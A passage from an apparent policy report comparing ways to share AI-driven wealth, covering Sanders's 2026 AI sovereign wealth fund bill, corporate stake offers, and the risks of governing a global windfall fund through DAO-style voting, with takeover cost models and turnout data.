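1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), which Malaysia's government set up in 2009, began with debt rather than savings. Najib Razak, then prime minister and finance minister, chaired its board of advisers, and its major decisions needed his written approval. According to the US Justice Department, officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from 1MDB between 2009 and 2015. They moved money through sham investments and companies with misleading names, and spent some of it on luxury homes, a yacht and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. About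 $681 million reached Najib's personal bank account. The $4.5 billion is roughly 145 times what attackers kept from the four DAO takeovers of 2026.

Malaysia had the usual checks, but Najib could weaken them. In 2015 he replaced the attorney general during the investigation of 1MDB, and the new attorney general cleared him the next year. The government also classified the auditor general's report as an official secret. Journalists and foreign prosecutors kept investigating, and in 2018 voters removed Najib's coalition, which had been in power for about six decades. Najib went to prison in 2022 for crimes involving a former 1MDB subsidiary, and a court convicted him in the main 1MDB case in December 2025.

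### What protected the successful funds

In both Alaska and Norway, taking money out requires a public decision by elected representatives, who don't manage the investments. At 1MDB, one man had power over the deals and over the officials who were supposed to investigate them. Regular public accounts also matter, because voters can't object to withdrawals they don't know about.

A constitutional lock is useful but not essential, since Norway has done without one. But Norway had a capable civil service, a free press and broad political agreement before it set up its fund. Four cases are too few to show how much of the fund's success came from its rules and how much from these conditions.

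Courts and elections are also slow. Alaska's courts took almost a year to decide the dividend case and then upheld the cut. Malaysians voted Najib out nine years after 1MDB was founded. A public fund's members usually have more legal protection than a DAO's members, but a family that needs this month's payment may not be able to wait for a court.

### Senator Sanders's 50% stake

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI data centers, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Including hardware and robots is sensible because Growiec and colleagues warn that most of the income may end up there. Google, Microsoft and other companies that also have non-AI businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest.

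Each company would issue the government enough new shares to give it a 50% stake. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a founder who owned 10% would then own 5%. The company would pay no cash, so existing shareholders would bear the cost. Whenever it issued more shares, including to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the government to keep the public's stake at 50%.

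The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value from share prices in June 2026 and promises a first payment of more than $1,000 per person. With a US population of about 345 million, the calculation is

$7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 345 million people = about $1,014 each

People could not count on receiving this amount. The bill only authorizes Congress to withdraw 5% a year, so Congress would still have to vote for each payment, as Alaska's legislature does. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing, which the bill lists alongside direct payments.

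The fund might not have the cash either. The bill doesn't require it to sell shares to make payments. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, though he accepts that many AI companies are not profitable. Since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, notes that technology companies typically pay dividends at about a tenth of the rate Sanders needs. If the AI companies paid 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per person.

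Cameron concludes that the fund can't both keep control of the companies and pay out cash, because it would have to sell shares to raise the money. This is a serious problem while AI companies are reinvesting everything they earn. It would shrink if they became profitable enough to pay large dividends and still grow, which is the future the fund is meant for. The fund could also use its votes to demand higher dividends sooner, though this would slow the companies' growth.

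Payments would also vary more than Alaska's because the bill uses the fund's average value over one year instead of five. If the fund's value halved and stayed there, the amount available would halve within about a year. With a five-year average, it would fall by about 10% once the first bad year entered the average. Sanders's office says that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would lose no money of its own because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose income.

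### A commission with half the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. It would elect as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. Sanders wants them to be able to block AI developments that would harm the public, including those that would cause widespread job losses.

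The president would appoint the commissioners for five years, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies, take a job with one within five years of leaving, or use the fund for bailouts. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. These protections are much stronger than 1MDB's were, but when one party controls both houses of Congress, its leaders would write every list.

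The bill, now numbered S. 4825, has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or shareholders could challenge it as unconstitutional. However, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) describes a Verasight poll of 1,690 US adults in which 69% supported transferring half of the companies' stock to a public fund, and 64% still did when the question named Sanders.

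### Smaller stakes, taxes and personal accounts

**OpenAI** followed its April policy paper with talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares, the Financial Times reported in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Sam Altman wanted every leading US AI developer to give the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6, so such a fund would need many more companies, or much higher valuations, to make a real difference to household income.

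Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary. A week later, Smillie (2026) quoted Altman as saying there were "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the plan. OpenAI does not appear to have transferred any shares to the government.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put more weight on taxes in a June 2026 essay. Amodei wrote that many people would need long-term income support if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Taxes on the relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income, and "universal capital accounts" could give people investments of their own. A tax would not make the government a shareholder, but future legislators would have to keep the tax and the payments in place.

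In October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily promised a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its shares if stockholders agreed, as Diamandis (2026) reports in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*. That stake would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion at the reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic's board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. Within days, Elon Musk announced a gift of SpaceX shares for American children. Diamandis calculates that the two gifts together equal roughly two days of American paychecks.

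**The Trump administration** has discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies but has not published a plan. President Trump ordered officials to draft plans for a national wealth fund in 2025, and in June 2026 he suggested that AI companies could give "pieces" to the public. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes two options officials reportedly considered: a sovereign wealth fund and AI shares in children's savings accounts. When TIME asked Trump about government stakes in October, he replied, "I might." Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration in June, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026).

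The US government already owns stakes in companies, including an $8.9 billion investment in Intel. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, called such stakes "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". But Fortune (2026) found that the stakes lacked the safeguards Congress attached to the $700 billion bank rescue of 2008, which had a special inspector general, a congressional panel and regular audits. Even with those safeguards, the inspector general complained that taxpayers weren't learning what the banks did with the money.

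**Brad Gerstner**, an investor, promoted the idea behind Trump Accounts, which opened on July 6, 2026. Pirate Wires reports that every American child born from 2025 to 2028 gets an investment account with $1,000 from the Treasury. At 7% annual growth, that $1,000 would be worth about $3,400 after 18 years, before inflation. This is the only proposal here that already operates nationally, and each child owns the money personally, but it offers nothing to an adult who loses a job to AI. The law that created the accounts called for funds that track a broad index of US companies, so children gain from AI only as far as those companies do.

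Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliament's Business and Trade Committee, has suggested a way for a country to share in the gains from AI even if the biggest AI companies are foreign. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the profit when public money, infrastructure or data helped to create it. Data center developers in Britain badly need electricity, and the grid has offered Microsoft and others connection dates as late as 2033. The government could give companies faster connections in return for a stake in their projects.

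In August 2026, Byrne published a proposal to build on Britain's Sovereign AI fund, which has £500 million, or about £7 per person, to invest in start-ups. A small fund could grow if the state bargained well, but the state would have to avoid charging so much that companies chose to build elsewhere. The government does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

### How much control would citizens have?

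In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (June 2026), Trammell and Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, rank such proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. They place philanthropy lowest because the recipients depend entirely on the owners' goodwill. Next is a universal basic income, which people can influence only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate the owners.

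A public wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control, because their government is also a shareholder. The government can vote at company meetings and receive dividends even if the company moves abroad. Individual shares give citizens still more control, since they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state. In the most extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a "kill switch" for particular machines, so that people could turn off some of the economy's capital, much as workers today can go on strike.

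| Proposal | Place on Epoch AI's scale | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Public fund | In Congress; lapses on January 3, 2027 |
| OpenAI's reported 5% stake | Public fund or individual shares | Altman disputed the reports in July |
| Amodei's essay | Basic income or individual shares | Policy ideas, published in June |
| Trump administration | Public fund or individual shares | No detailed plan |
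| Gerstner's accounts | Individual shares | Open since July |
| Byrne's dividend fund | Public fund | Suggested in August |

Control matters because people who no longer earn wages may have little power to stop a government from cutting their payments. Trammell and Ho describe a theory that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because factories needed large numbers of educated workers, who could organize and strike. If machines replaced those workers, democracy might weaken. But Trammell and Ho also point out that rich countries already support many people who can't work, especially the elderly, which is a good reason not to be fatalistic.

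A government could pay everyone cash and let them decide whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might not be enough. People might save too little, small investors might be unable to invest in private companies, and wider ownership might protect everyone from a few very rich people gaining too much power. The last reason applies even if people handle their money well, because one person's decision to sell can leave everyone else with less protection.

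The scale is less useful for comparing proposals that fall in the same place. Alaska's fund and Sanders's fund are both public, but Alaska's owns small stakes in many companies, while Sanders's commission would hold half the votes in each company it covers. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that a commission that voted as the public wished could give citizens more influence than millions of scattered shareholders would have. A child with money in an index fund owns an investment, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes in the companies it holds.

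### When the government owns what it regulates

A government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to let it grow. If releasing a risky model would add $100 billion to the company's value, a government with a 5% stake would gain $5 billion, and one with a 50% stake $50 billion. Axios raised this concern about OpenAI's reported offer, since the government has to decide whether to limit the release of the company's models. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation and competition.

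The conflict already exists, because the federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. Sanders's commission would also have to protect public safety, even if that reduced profits. The greater danger may be that a government would use its shares to reward allies or punish critics. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

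Under the bill, a president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but this may not protect them much. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals, although they had similar protection by law.

Competition could suffer even if the commission stayed independent. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, notes that US law restricts people from serving as directors of two competing companies. Under the bill, one commission would choose directors for all the leading AI companies and give them the same goals. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but coordination would be hard to prove because directors could reach the same decisions just by following their instructions.

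Giving the fund shares without votes would avoid most of these problems, and the public could still receive dividends. But the fund would lose the power to stop harmful projects, which Sanders sees as one of its main purposes. Norway has tried to stay out of such disputes by buying small stakes in foreign companies, but it has still struggled. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

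### One industry and one country

Alaska and Norway reduced their risk by putting income from a single resource into a wide range of investments. Sanders's fund would do the opposite by holding only companies in one industry. The Congressional Research Service notes that railways, canals and the early internet all attracted too much investment before prices crashed. It also notes that eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500 index of US shares. Many Americans' pensions therefore already depend heavily on the same companies.

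One argument for concentrating the fund in AI companies anyway is that it would pay the most when people most needed it, because AI companies would probably be very profitable if AI replaced most workers. If AI disappointed, the fund would pay little, but people would still have their wages. The argument fails if an AI bust causes a recession, because people could then lose their jobs and payments together.

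Zuckerman reports another common objection, that the US government runs a deficit and would have to borrow to invest. This objection applies to a fund that buys shares, but much less to Sanders's fund, which would receive shares as a tax. The government could still use those shares to reduce its debt, so paying a dividend would mean giving up some of that reduction.

Nearly all these plans would also share the gains only within a single country. Sanders's bill justifies public ownership by describing AI as a product of "the collective knowledge of humanity", but only people in the United States would benefit. Dividing the same $350 billion among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would give each about $43 a year, which would mean far more to someone in a very poor country than to most Americans.

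Other governments could set up their own funds, but they can't tax half the shares of an American company. Byrne's approach would work best in countries that have something AI companies want, such as spare electricity or a large market. A government with savings can buy AI shares, as Norway does. A poor country with neither savings nor anything AI companies want would depend on foreign governments or companies to include its people.

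## How far do findings about DAOs apply to an AI windfall fund?

Nobody has run a fund that pays everyone on Earth, so DAOs provide evidence only by analogy. A windfall fund could have legal protections and identified members, which most DAOs lack. But it would hold far more money, and each member would have very little at stake.

### Why a windfall fund might do better

Researchers have mostly studied DAOs that run financial software. Balietti and colleagues call finance perhaps the most successful use of DAOs, though other DAOs pay for scientific research, own digital art or invest in start-ups. Members of a lending DAO vote on interest rates and on how risky its loans can be. Many hold their tokens as an investment and can sell them if they no longer want to be involved. Someone who relies on an AI fund to buy food might follow its decisions more closely than these investors follow a DAO's.

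Some of the DAOs that attackers robbed were small or nearly abandoned. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tended to be more at risk, probably because they have fewer resources for defense. A fund with hundreds of billions of dollars could pay people to read every proposal and warn members about dangerous ones.

Still, a large DAO doesn't necessarily have many voters. Arbitrum, a network that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper, has one of the best-known DAOs. As of March 2024, holders had voted with an average of only 0.72% of the token supply in its five most recent treasury votes. An active community doesn't prevent takeovers either. Balietti and colleagues recount that in mid-2024, a trader known as Humpy gathered enough tokens at Compound to pass a proposal moving some of its assets to a vault that Humpy controlled.

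The law could make a bigger difference, because the fund's beneficiaries could sue its trustees. A fund that checks its members' identities could also help the police find a thief, while anyone can attack an ordinary DAO from an anonymous wallet. But these protections come from trust law and identity checks, so a conventional fund could have them too.

We also can't use research on DAOs to estimate how likely a theft would be. Madhwal and colleagues use past failures as examples of what can go wrong and don't estimate how often it does. The evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how a takeover would work than for predicting whether a windfall fund would suffer one.

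### How much attention is $60 worth?

In the windfall clause example, one company gives away $488.12 billion in a year. Divided equally among today's 8.2 billion people, that is about $60 each in 2010 dollars, or roughly $90 at current prices. Sixty dollars is nearly three weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day, but it is too little to give most people in rich countries a reason to spend much time studying the fund.

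Suppose a proposal would divert a tenth of the money to a bad cause, which would cost each member $6. If 5% of members vote, about the share of tokens used in a typical DAO vote, there are 410 million voters. One more vote is most likely to matter when opinion is evenly split. The chance that *n* other voters tie exactly is then about

√(2 ÷ (π × n))

which is 1 in 25,000 for 410 million voters. Multiplying that by $6 makes the vote worth about a fortieth of a cent to the person casting it. In a less even contest, it would be worth far less.

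The same vote is worth much more to the members as a whole, because a 1-in-25,000 chance of saving $48.8 billion has an expected value of about $2 million. A person who cares about strangers therefore has a good reason to vote in a close contest, even though a selfish person does not. The fund would depend on public spirit much more than a DAO with a few large investors does.

The time members spend following the fund would also add up. If every member spent one hour a year on it and valued that hour at $10, the total would be $82 billion, about a sixth of the money distributed. Most people would save time by relying on someone else to watch the fund, but that person might miss something or take a bribe.

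A thief could exploit this by taking very little from each member. A proposal that diverted 0.1% of the year's money would bring in $488 million, more than twice the damage at Beanstalk, and cost each member six cents. DAO members also chose to join, whereas a universal fund would include billions of people who never asked to govern anything. For both reasons, the DAO record may understate the risk.

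### When a takeover pays

Suppose the fund issues tradable tokens whose only value is their claim on its money. If the fund holds F, all the tokens together are worth F, so an attacker can outvote members who normally cast a share t of them for about t × F. The attacker then passes a proposal that takes a share e of the fund. If the attacker's tokens are worthless afterward,

profit = e × F − t × F = (e − t) × F

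The takeover is therefore profitable whenever the share of the fund that the attacker can extract is larger than turnout. This is a special case of the cost-of-takeover condition for DAOs, in which the price of a token is tied to the money behind it. The size of the fund doesn't affect the result, because votes in a fund with ten times as much money cost ten times as much.

A larger fund would still need protection from larger attackers. With $500 billion in the fund and 5% turnout, an attacker would need about $25 billion to take control. Few people could raise that much, but the company that paid for the fund could easily afford it. With the $5 trillion profit in the windfall clause example, the company would earn that amount in less than two days.

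A cap on withdrawals below turnout removes the gain, provided the attacker is left with worthless tokens. With 5% turnout and a 4% cap, the attacker would spend $25 billion to take $20 billion. But attackers can often resell their tokens. If buyers pay what the tokens' remaining claim is worth, the attacker gets back t × (1 − e) × F, and

profit = e × F − t × F + t × (1 − e) × F = e × (1 − t) × F

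This is positive for any theft. The attacker keeps everything they steal but bears only a small part of the loss, because other people own most of the tokens. The table uses a $500 billion fund and 5% turnout.

| Share taken | Money taken | Profit if the tokens become worthless | Profit if the attacker resells them at their remaining claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 billion | −$15 billion | $9.5 billion |
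| 5% | $25 billion | $0 | $23.75 billion |
| 10% | $50 billion | $25 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 50% | $250 billion | $225 billion | $237.5 billion |

A real attacker would probably recover something in between. If they could resell their tokens for half the value of the remaining claim, they would break even by stealing about 2.6% of the fund, so a 4% cap would be too high. Locking staked tokens for months after a vote would make the cap more reliable.

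The calculation assumes that the attacker can buy the tokens without raising their price, that usual voters neither sell to the attacker nor recruit others, and that no quorum requires more votes. It also ignores the risk of prison. These simplifications make a takeover look easier than it would be in practice. Other assumptions make the fund look safer. One is that the 4% cap limits the total theft, whereas a cap of 1% a month would let an attacker take 5.9% in six months. Another is that turnout is dependable, since a 4% cap offers little protection on a day when members cast only 2% of the tokens.

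A fund meant to pay out most of its income each year could not cap all its spending at 4%. It could exempt equal payments to members and apply the cap only to money that voters can send elsewhere.

### If members cannot sell their votes

Now suppose each person has one vote and nobody can legally sell it. An attacker might still rent accounts or bribe their owners. If a vote costs b and each member's share of the fund is worth s, the attack pays when

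e > t × b ÷ s

If a vote sells for $10, each member's share is $60 and turnout is 5%, an attacker breaks even by stealing only 0.8% of the money. A tradable token costs its buyer the full $60 because it includes the payment as well as the vote. A bribed member keeps the payment, so they may accept much less. A ban on selling votes can therefore make an attack cheaper if members just sell them in secret instead.

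The ban on selling votes would still help, because an attacker would need to make secret deals with about 410 million people, whereas someone can buy a DAO's tokens on an exchange within hours. If the ban worked completely, votes would have no price, and an attacker would have to mislead voters or win over their delegates. Equal votes that nobody can sell would also prevent the concentrated ownership found in most DAOs, though delegation could concentrate votes again.

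### Turnout in companies, cooperatives and elections

Low turnout is common in large organizations unrelated to blockchains. The figures below are not directly comparable because some count shares or accounts and others count people.

| Voters | What the figure counts | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| DAO token holders, median DAO | Tokens | 4.3% |
| US institutional investors, 2025 | Shares | 76.6% |
| US retail investors, 2025 | Shares | 28% |
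| US retail investors, 2015–2017 | Accounts | 11% |
| Nationwide, 2025 | People | About 4% |
| Coventry Building Society, 2026 | People | 4.9% |
| LPEA, 2026 | People | 21% |
| Migros, 2022 | People | 29% |
| National elections, 2023 average | People of voting age | 55.5% |

The 2025 figures for US companies come from Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025), which tracks votes at the brokers and banks Broadridge serves. Institutions such as pension funds vote at high rates, which keeps the overall figure high. The average company meeting in 2026 had 84% of shares represented, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026). Brokers can raise that number by voting on routine matters for customers who don't respond.

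Small investors are a better comparison for members of a windfall fund. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, examined voting records from 46 million US accounts. Retail investors voted 32% of their shares, but only 11% of accounts voted, because larger investors took part more often. Only 3% voted among the smallest fifth of accounts, which averaged $588. If a member received $60 a year forever, their stake would be worth about $1,200 today at 5% interest, closer to those accounts than to the median account of about $13,000.

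Members of building societies, British savings and mortgage lenders owned by their customers, also rarely vote. Coventry Building Society's *AGM results* (2026) reports 61,122 voters, or 4.93% of those eligible. Nationwide, the largest building society, has more than 16 million members. Its *Results of AGM* (2025) shows about 668,000 votes on the first resolution, in a year with the most votes for a decade. Turnout among those eligible may have been a little above 4%, since some members may not have had a vote. In Nationwide's *AGM results* (2026), the count fell to about 613,000.

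Turnout at these two societies is about as low as in a typical DAO, but it is much less dangerous. Nobody can buy a majority of their votes on an exchange, and members vote on directors, auditors and executive pay rather than on code that sends out money. Low turnout is therefore a poor reason to expect a takeover unless people can also buy votes and use them to control the money directly.

Some cooperatives have higher turnout. LPEA, an electricity cooperative in Colorado, had a turnout of 21% in its board election (LPEA 2026). ILSR's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* found rates of 4%, 17% and 31% at three others between 2006 and 2011. In 2022, more than 630,000 of the 2.2 million members of Migros, a Swiss supermarket cooperative, voted on whether to keep its ban on selling alcohol, a turnout of 29% (Peter 2022, *Migros to remain alcohol free*). This suggests that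 an organization with millions of members can attract many voters when it asks about something they understand.

National elections attract more people still. Geo News' *Disputed elections becoming a global phenomenon* (2024) reports that the average share of voting-age people who voted fell from 65.2% in 2008 to 55.5% in 2023. Turnout varies widely by country. International IDEA's *Voter Turnout Database* puts 2025 turnout among registered voters at 90.67% in Australia, where voting is compulsory, and 43.28% in Albania. A windfall fund could not count on such turnout, because an election decides taxes, schools and wars, while a vote on the fund might affect a few dollars.

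### What makes people vote, and what happens to those who don't

In the standard model that Brav and colleagues use, whether a person votes depends on their stake, their chance of changing the result, the cost of voting and the satisfaction of taking part. DAO designers usually try to lower the cost, but satisfaction also matters in a huge fund, because each member has almost no chance of changing the result.

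The researchers found evidence for all these influences. People voted more when they had larger stakes, when a company was performing badly, and at special meetings, where 15% of accounts took part. They voted less when they could not use their preferred voting method. People in counties with high turnout in political elections were more likely to vote their shares. Even some people with a negligible chance of affecting the result took part. A fund might therefore do better with a few simple, important votes than with frequent technical ones.

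The fund could also offer voters a small reward. Migros gave voters free chocolate in 2022, according to Le News' *Migros to stay alcohol free after clear no vote* (2022), and turnout reached a record. The question was unusually interesting, so the chocolate may have made little difference. If the windfall fund paid $1 to each voter and half its members took part, the reward would cost $4.1 billion, or 0.8% of the money. Raising turnout from 5% to 50% would increase the break-even theft at $10 a vote from 0.8% of the money to 8.3%. But people who voted only to get the dollar might not read the proposal.

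People who don't vote can have different views from those who do. Brav and colleagues found that, compared with institutions, retail investors with small stakes supported environmental and social proposals more often, and those with large stakes less often. So when few small investors vote, companies hear fewer opinions and a different mix of them.

In a windfall fund, people who don't vote could lose their money. If 410 million voters could divide the whole $488.12 billion among themselves, each would get about $1,190 instead of $60. Slightly more than half of them, only 2.5% of all members, could pass the proposal. To prevent this, the fund's founders would have to make sure an ordinary vote couldn't change the equal payments. They could require a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, to approve any change. With low turnout, such a majority would be almost impossible to reach,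 but that is acceptable because it protects people who aren't paying attention.

### What a DAO could do without governing the fund

Trustees could run the fund and use a DAO's tools for limited tasks. For example, they could publish the fund's accounts on a public blockchain, giving members the information that Nauru's islanders lacked. But a blockchain can't confirm the value of a building or a private company, so the fund would still need auditors. Trustees should also avoid publishing payments that can be traced to individuals, since this could put vulnerable people at risk.

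Automatic payments through smart contracts would make it harder for an official to delay the money or skip a region, as long as the contract had money and an accurate list of members. But they can also spread mistakes quickly. In 2021, Compound's members approved an upgrade with an error that gave people tokens by accident. Madhwal and colleagues note that the repair had to go through the same slow voting process as the upgrade. A fund's trustees would need the power to pause payments, with a strict time limit so that they couldn't withhold money permanently.

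Members could also advise the trustees by voting on priorities. An attacker who bought these votes could not take money directly, because the trustees would have to agree. The trustees might also notice a technical fault and repeat the vote before spending anything, whereas a DAO might already have sent the money. For almost four months in 2021, a bug on the voting website Tally recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favor, and voters could not change them afterward. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug significantly affected any results.

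The disadvantage is that trustees can ignore members' advisory votes. Requiring trustees to publish a reason whenever they reject a vote would help, and members could have a binding vote on replacing them. That binding vote would need its own protection, because an attacker who could choose the trustees would not need to win any other vote.

### What blockchain cash payments have achieved

Aid agencies already use blockchains to pay people without asking them to govern anything. The largest example is Building Blocks, a privately managed network that the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, uses to deliver assistance. According to WFP's *Building Blocks*, the network supports 4 million people a month and has processed $555 million in cash-based transfers. That total is about a thousandth of what the windfall fund would distribute in a year.

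The savings have been modest. WFP estimates that Building Blocks has saved $3.5 million in bank fees, or 0.6% of the money processed. About $2.4 million of that came from Jordan, where the network supports 106,000 people, according to WFP's *People at the centre of humanitarian response*. An early assessment by CALP, a network of organizations that promotes cash aid, found that delivery costs were 1–3% lower but upfront costs were high. At the time, refugees could use an iris scan to buy food in selected supermarkets but could not withdraw cash.

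CALP attributed the savings to WFP running its own payment network instead of paying banks. No other organization helped run the blockchain at that stage, so WFP might have saved as much with an ordinary database. The case for a shared ledger is stronger when several agencies help the same people, because each agency can check who has already received support, which reduces duplicate payments and gaps in aid. The UN Innovation Network's *How the Building Blocks blockchain network is transforming humanitarian aid* adds that small charities can join without building their own system.

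A pilot in Nepal showed a clearer benefit in speed. The UN Innovation Network's *From weeks to minutes* describes an outside evaluation that compared users' reports with the times recorded on the ledger. Registered households received money within 24 hours instead of weeks. The pilot was small, and the 24 hours didn't include registration, which would probably be the hardest part of a global fund.

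The Marshall Islands offers the closest comparison, because it began paying a basic income to all its citizens in November 2025, at a cost of about $26 million a year. Citizens could choose to receive USDM1, a digital government bond worth one US dollar. The Stellar Development Foundation's *World's First OnChain Disbursement of Universal Basic Income* says the foundation made a multimillion-dollar grant to develop it. Only about 12 people chose USDM1. About 60% of the first payments went into bank accounts and nearly all the rest were paper checks, according to FinanceFeeds' *Marshall Islands Basic Income Initiative Attracts Crypto-Linked Backers*.

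Island Times' *Marshall Islands digital currency debuts this month in limited form* (2026) reports that a wider launch in March 2026 was scaled back to a small pilot. The trust fund that pays for the program allowed only bank deposits and checks, so people could not receive the currency directly from it. Marianas Variety's *Marshall Islands digital currency debuts this month in limited form* adds that the project was still looking for local businesses that would accept it. A windfall fund could face the same problems if its donors restricted how it could pay people or if recipients had nowhere to spend a token.

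On December 2, 2026, the government announced that US regulators had declared USDM1's registration effective, according to FinWave Japan's *マーシャル諸島、利付の米国債担保オンチェーン国債USDM1のSEC登録が有効と発表* (2026). Each token is backed by short-term US government debt and cash, so its value should be much steadier than that of World's WLD. The registration may make USDM1 more useful to investors and for sending money abroad, but it does not by itself change the trust fund's payment rules or lead shops on remote islands to accept the token.
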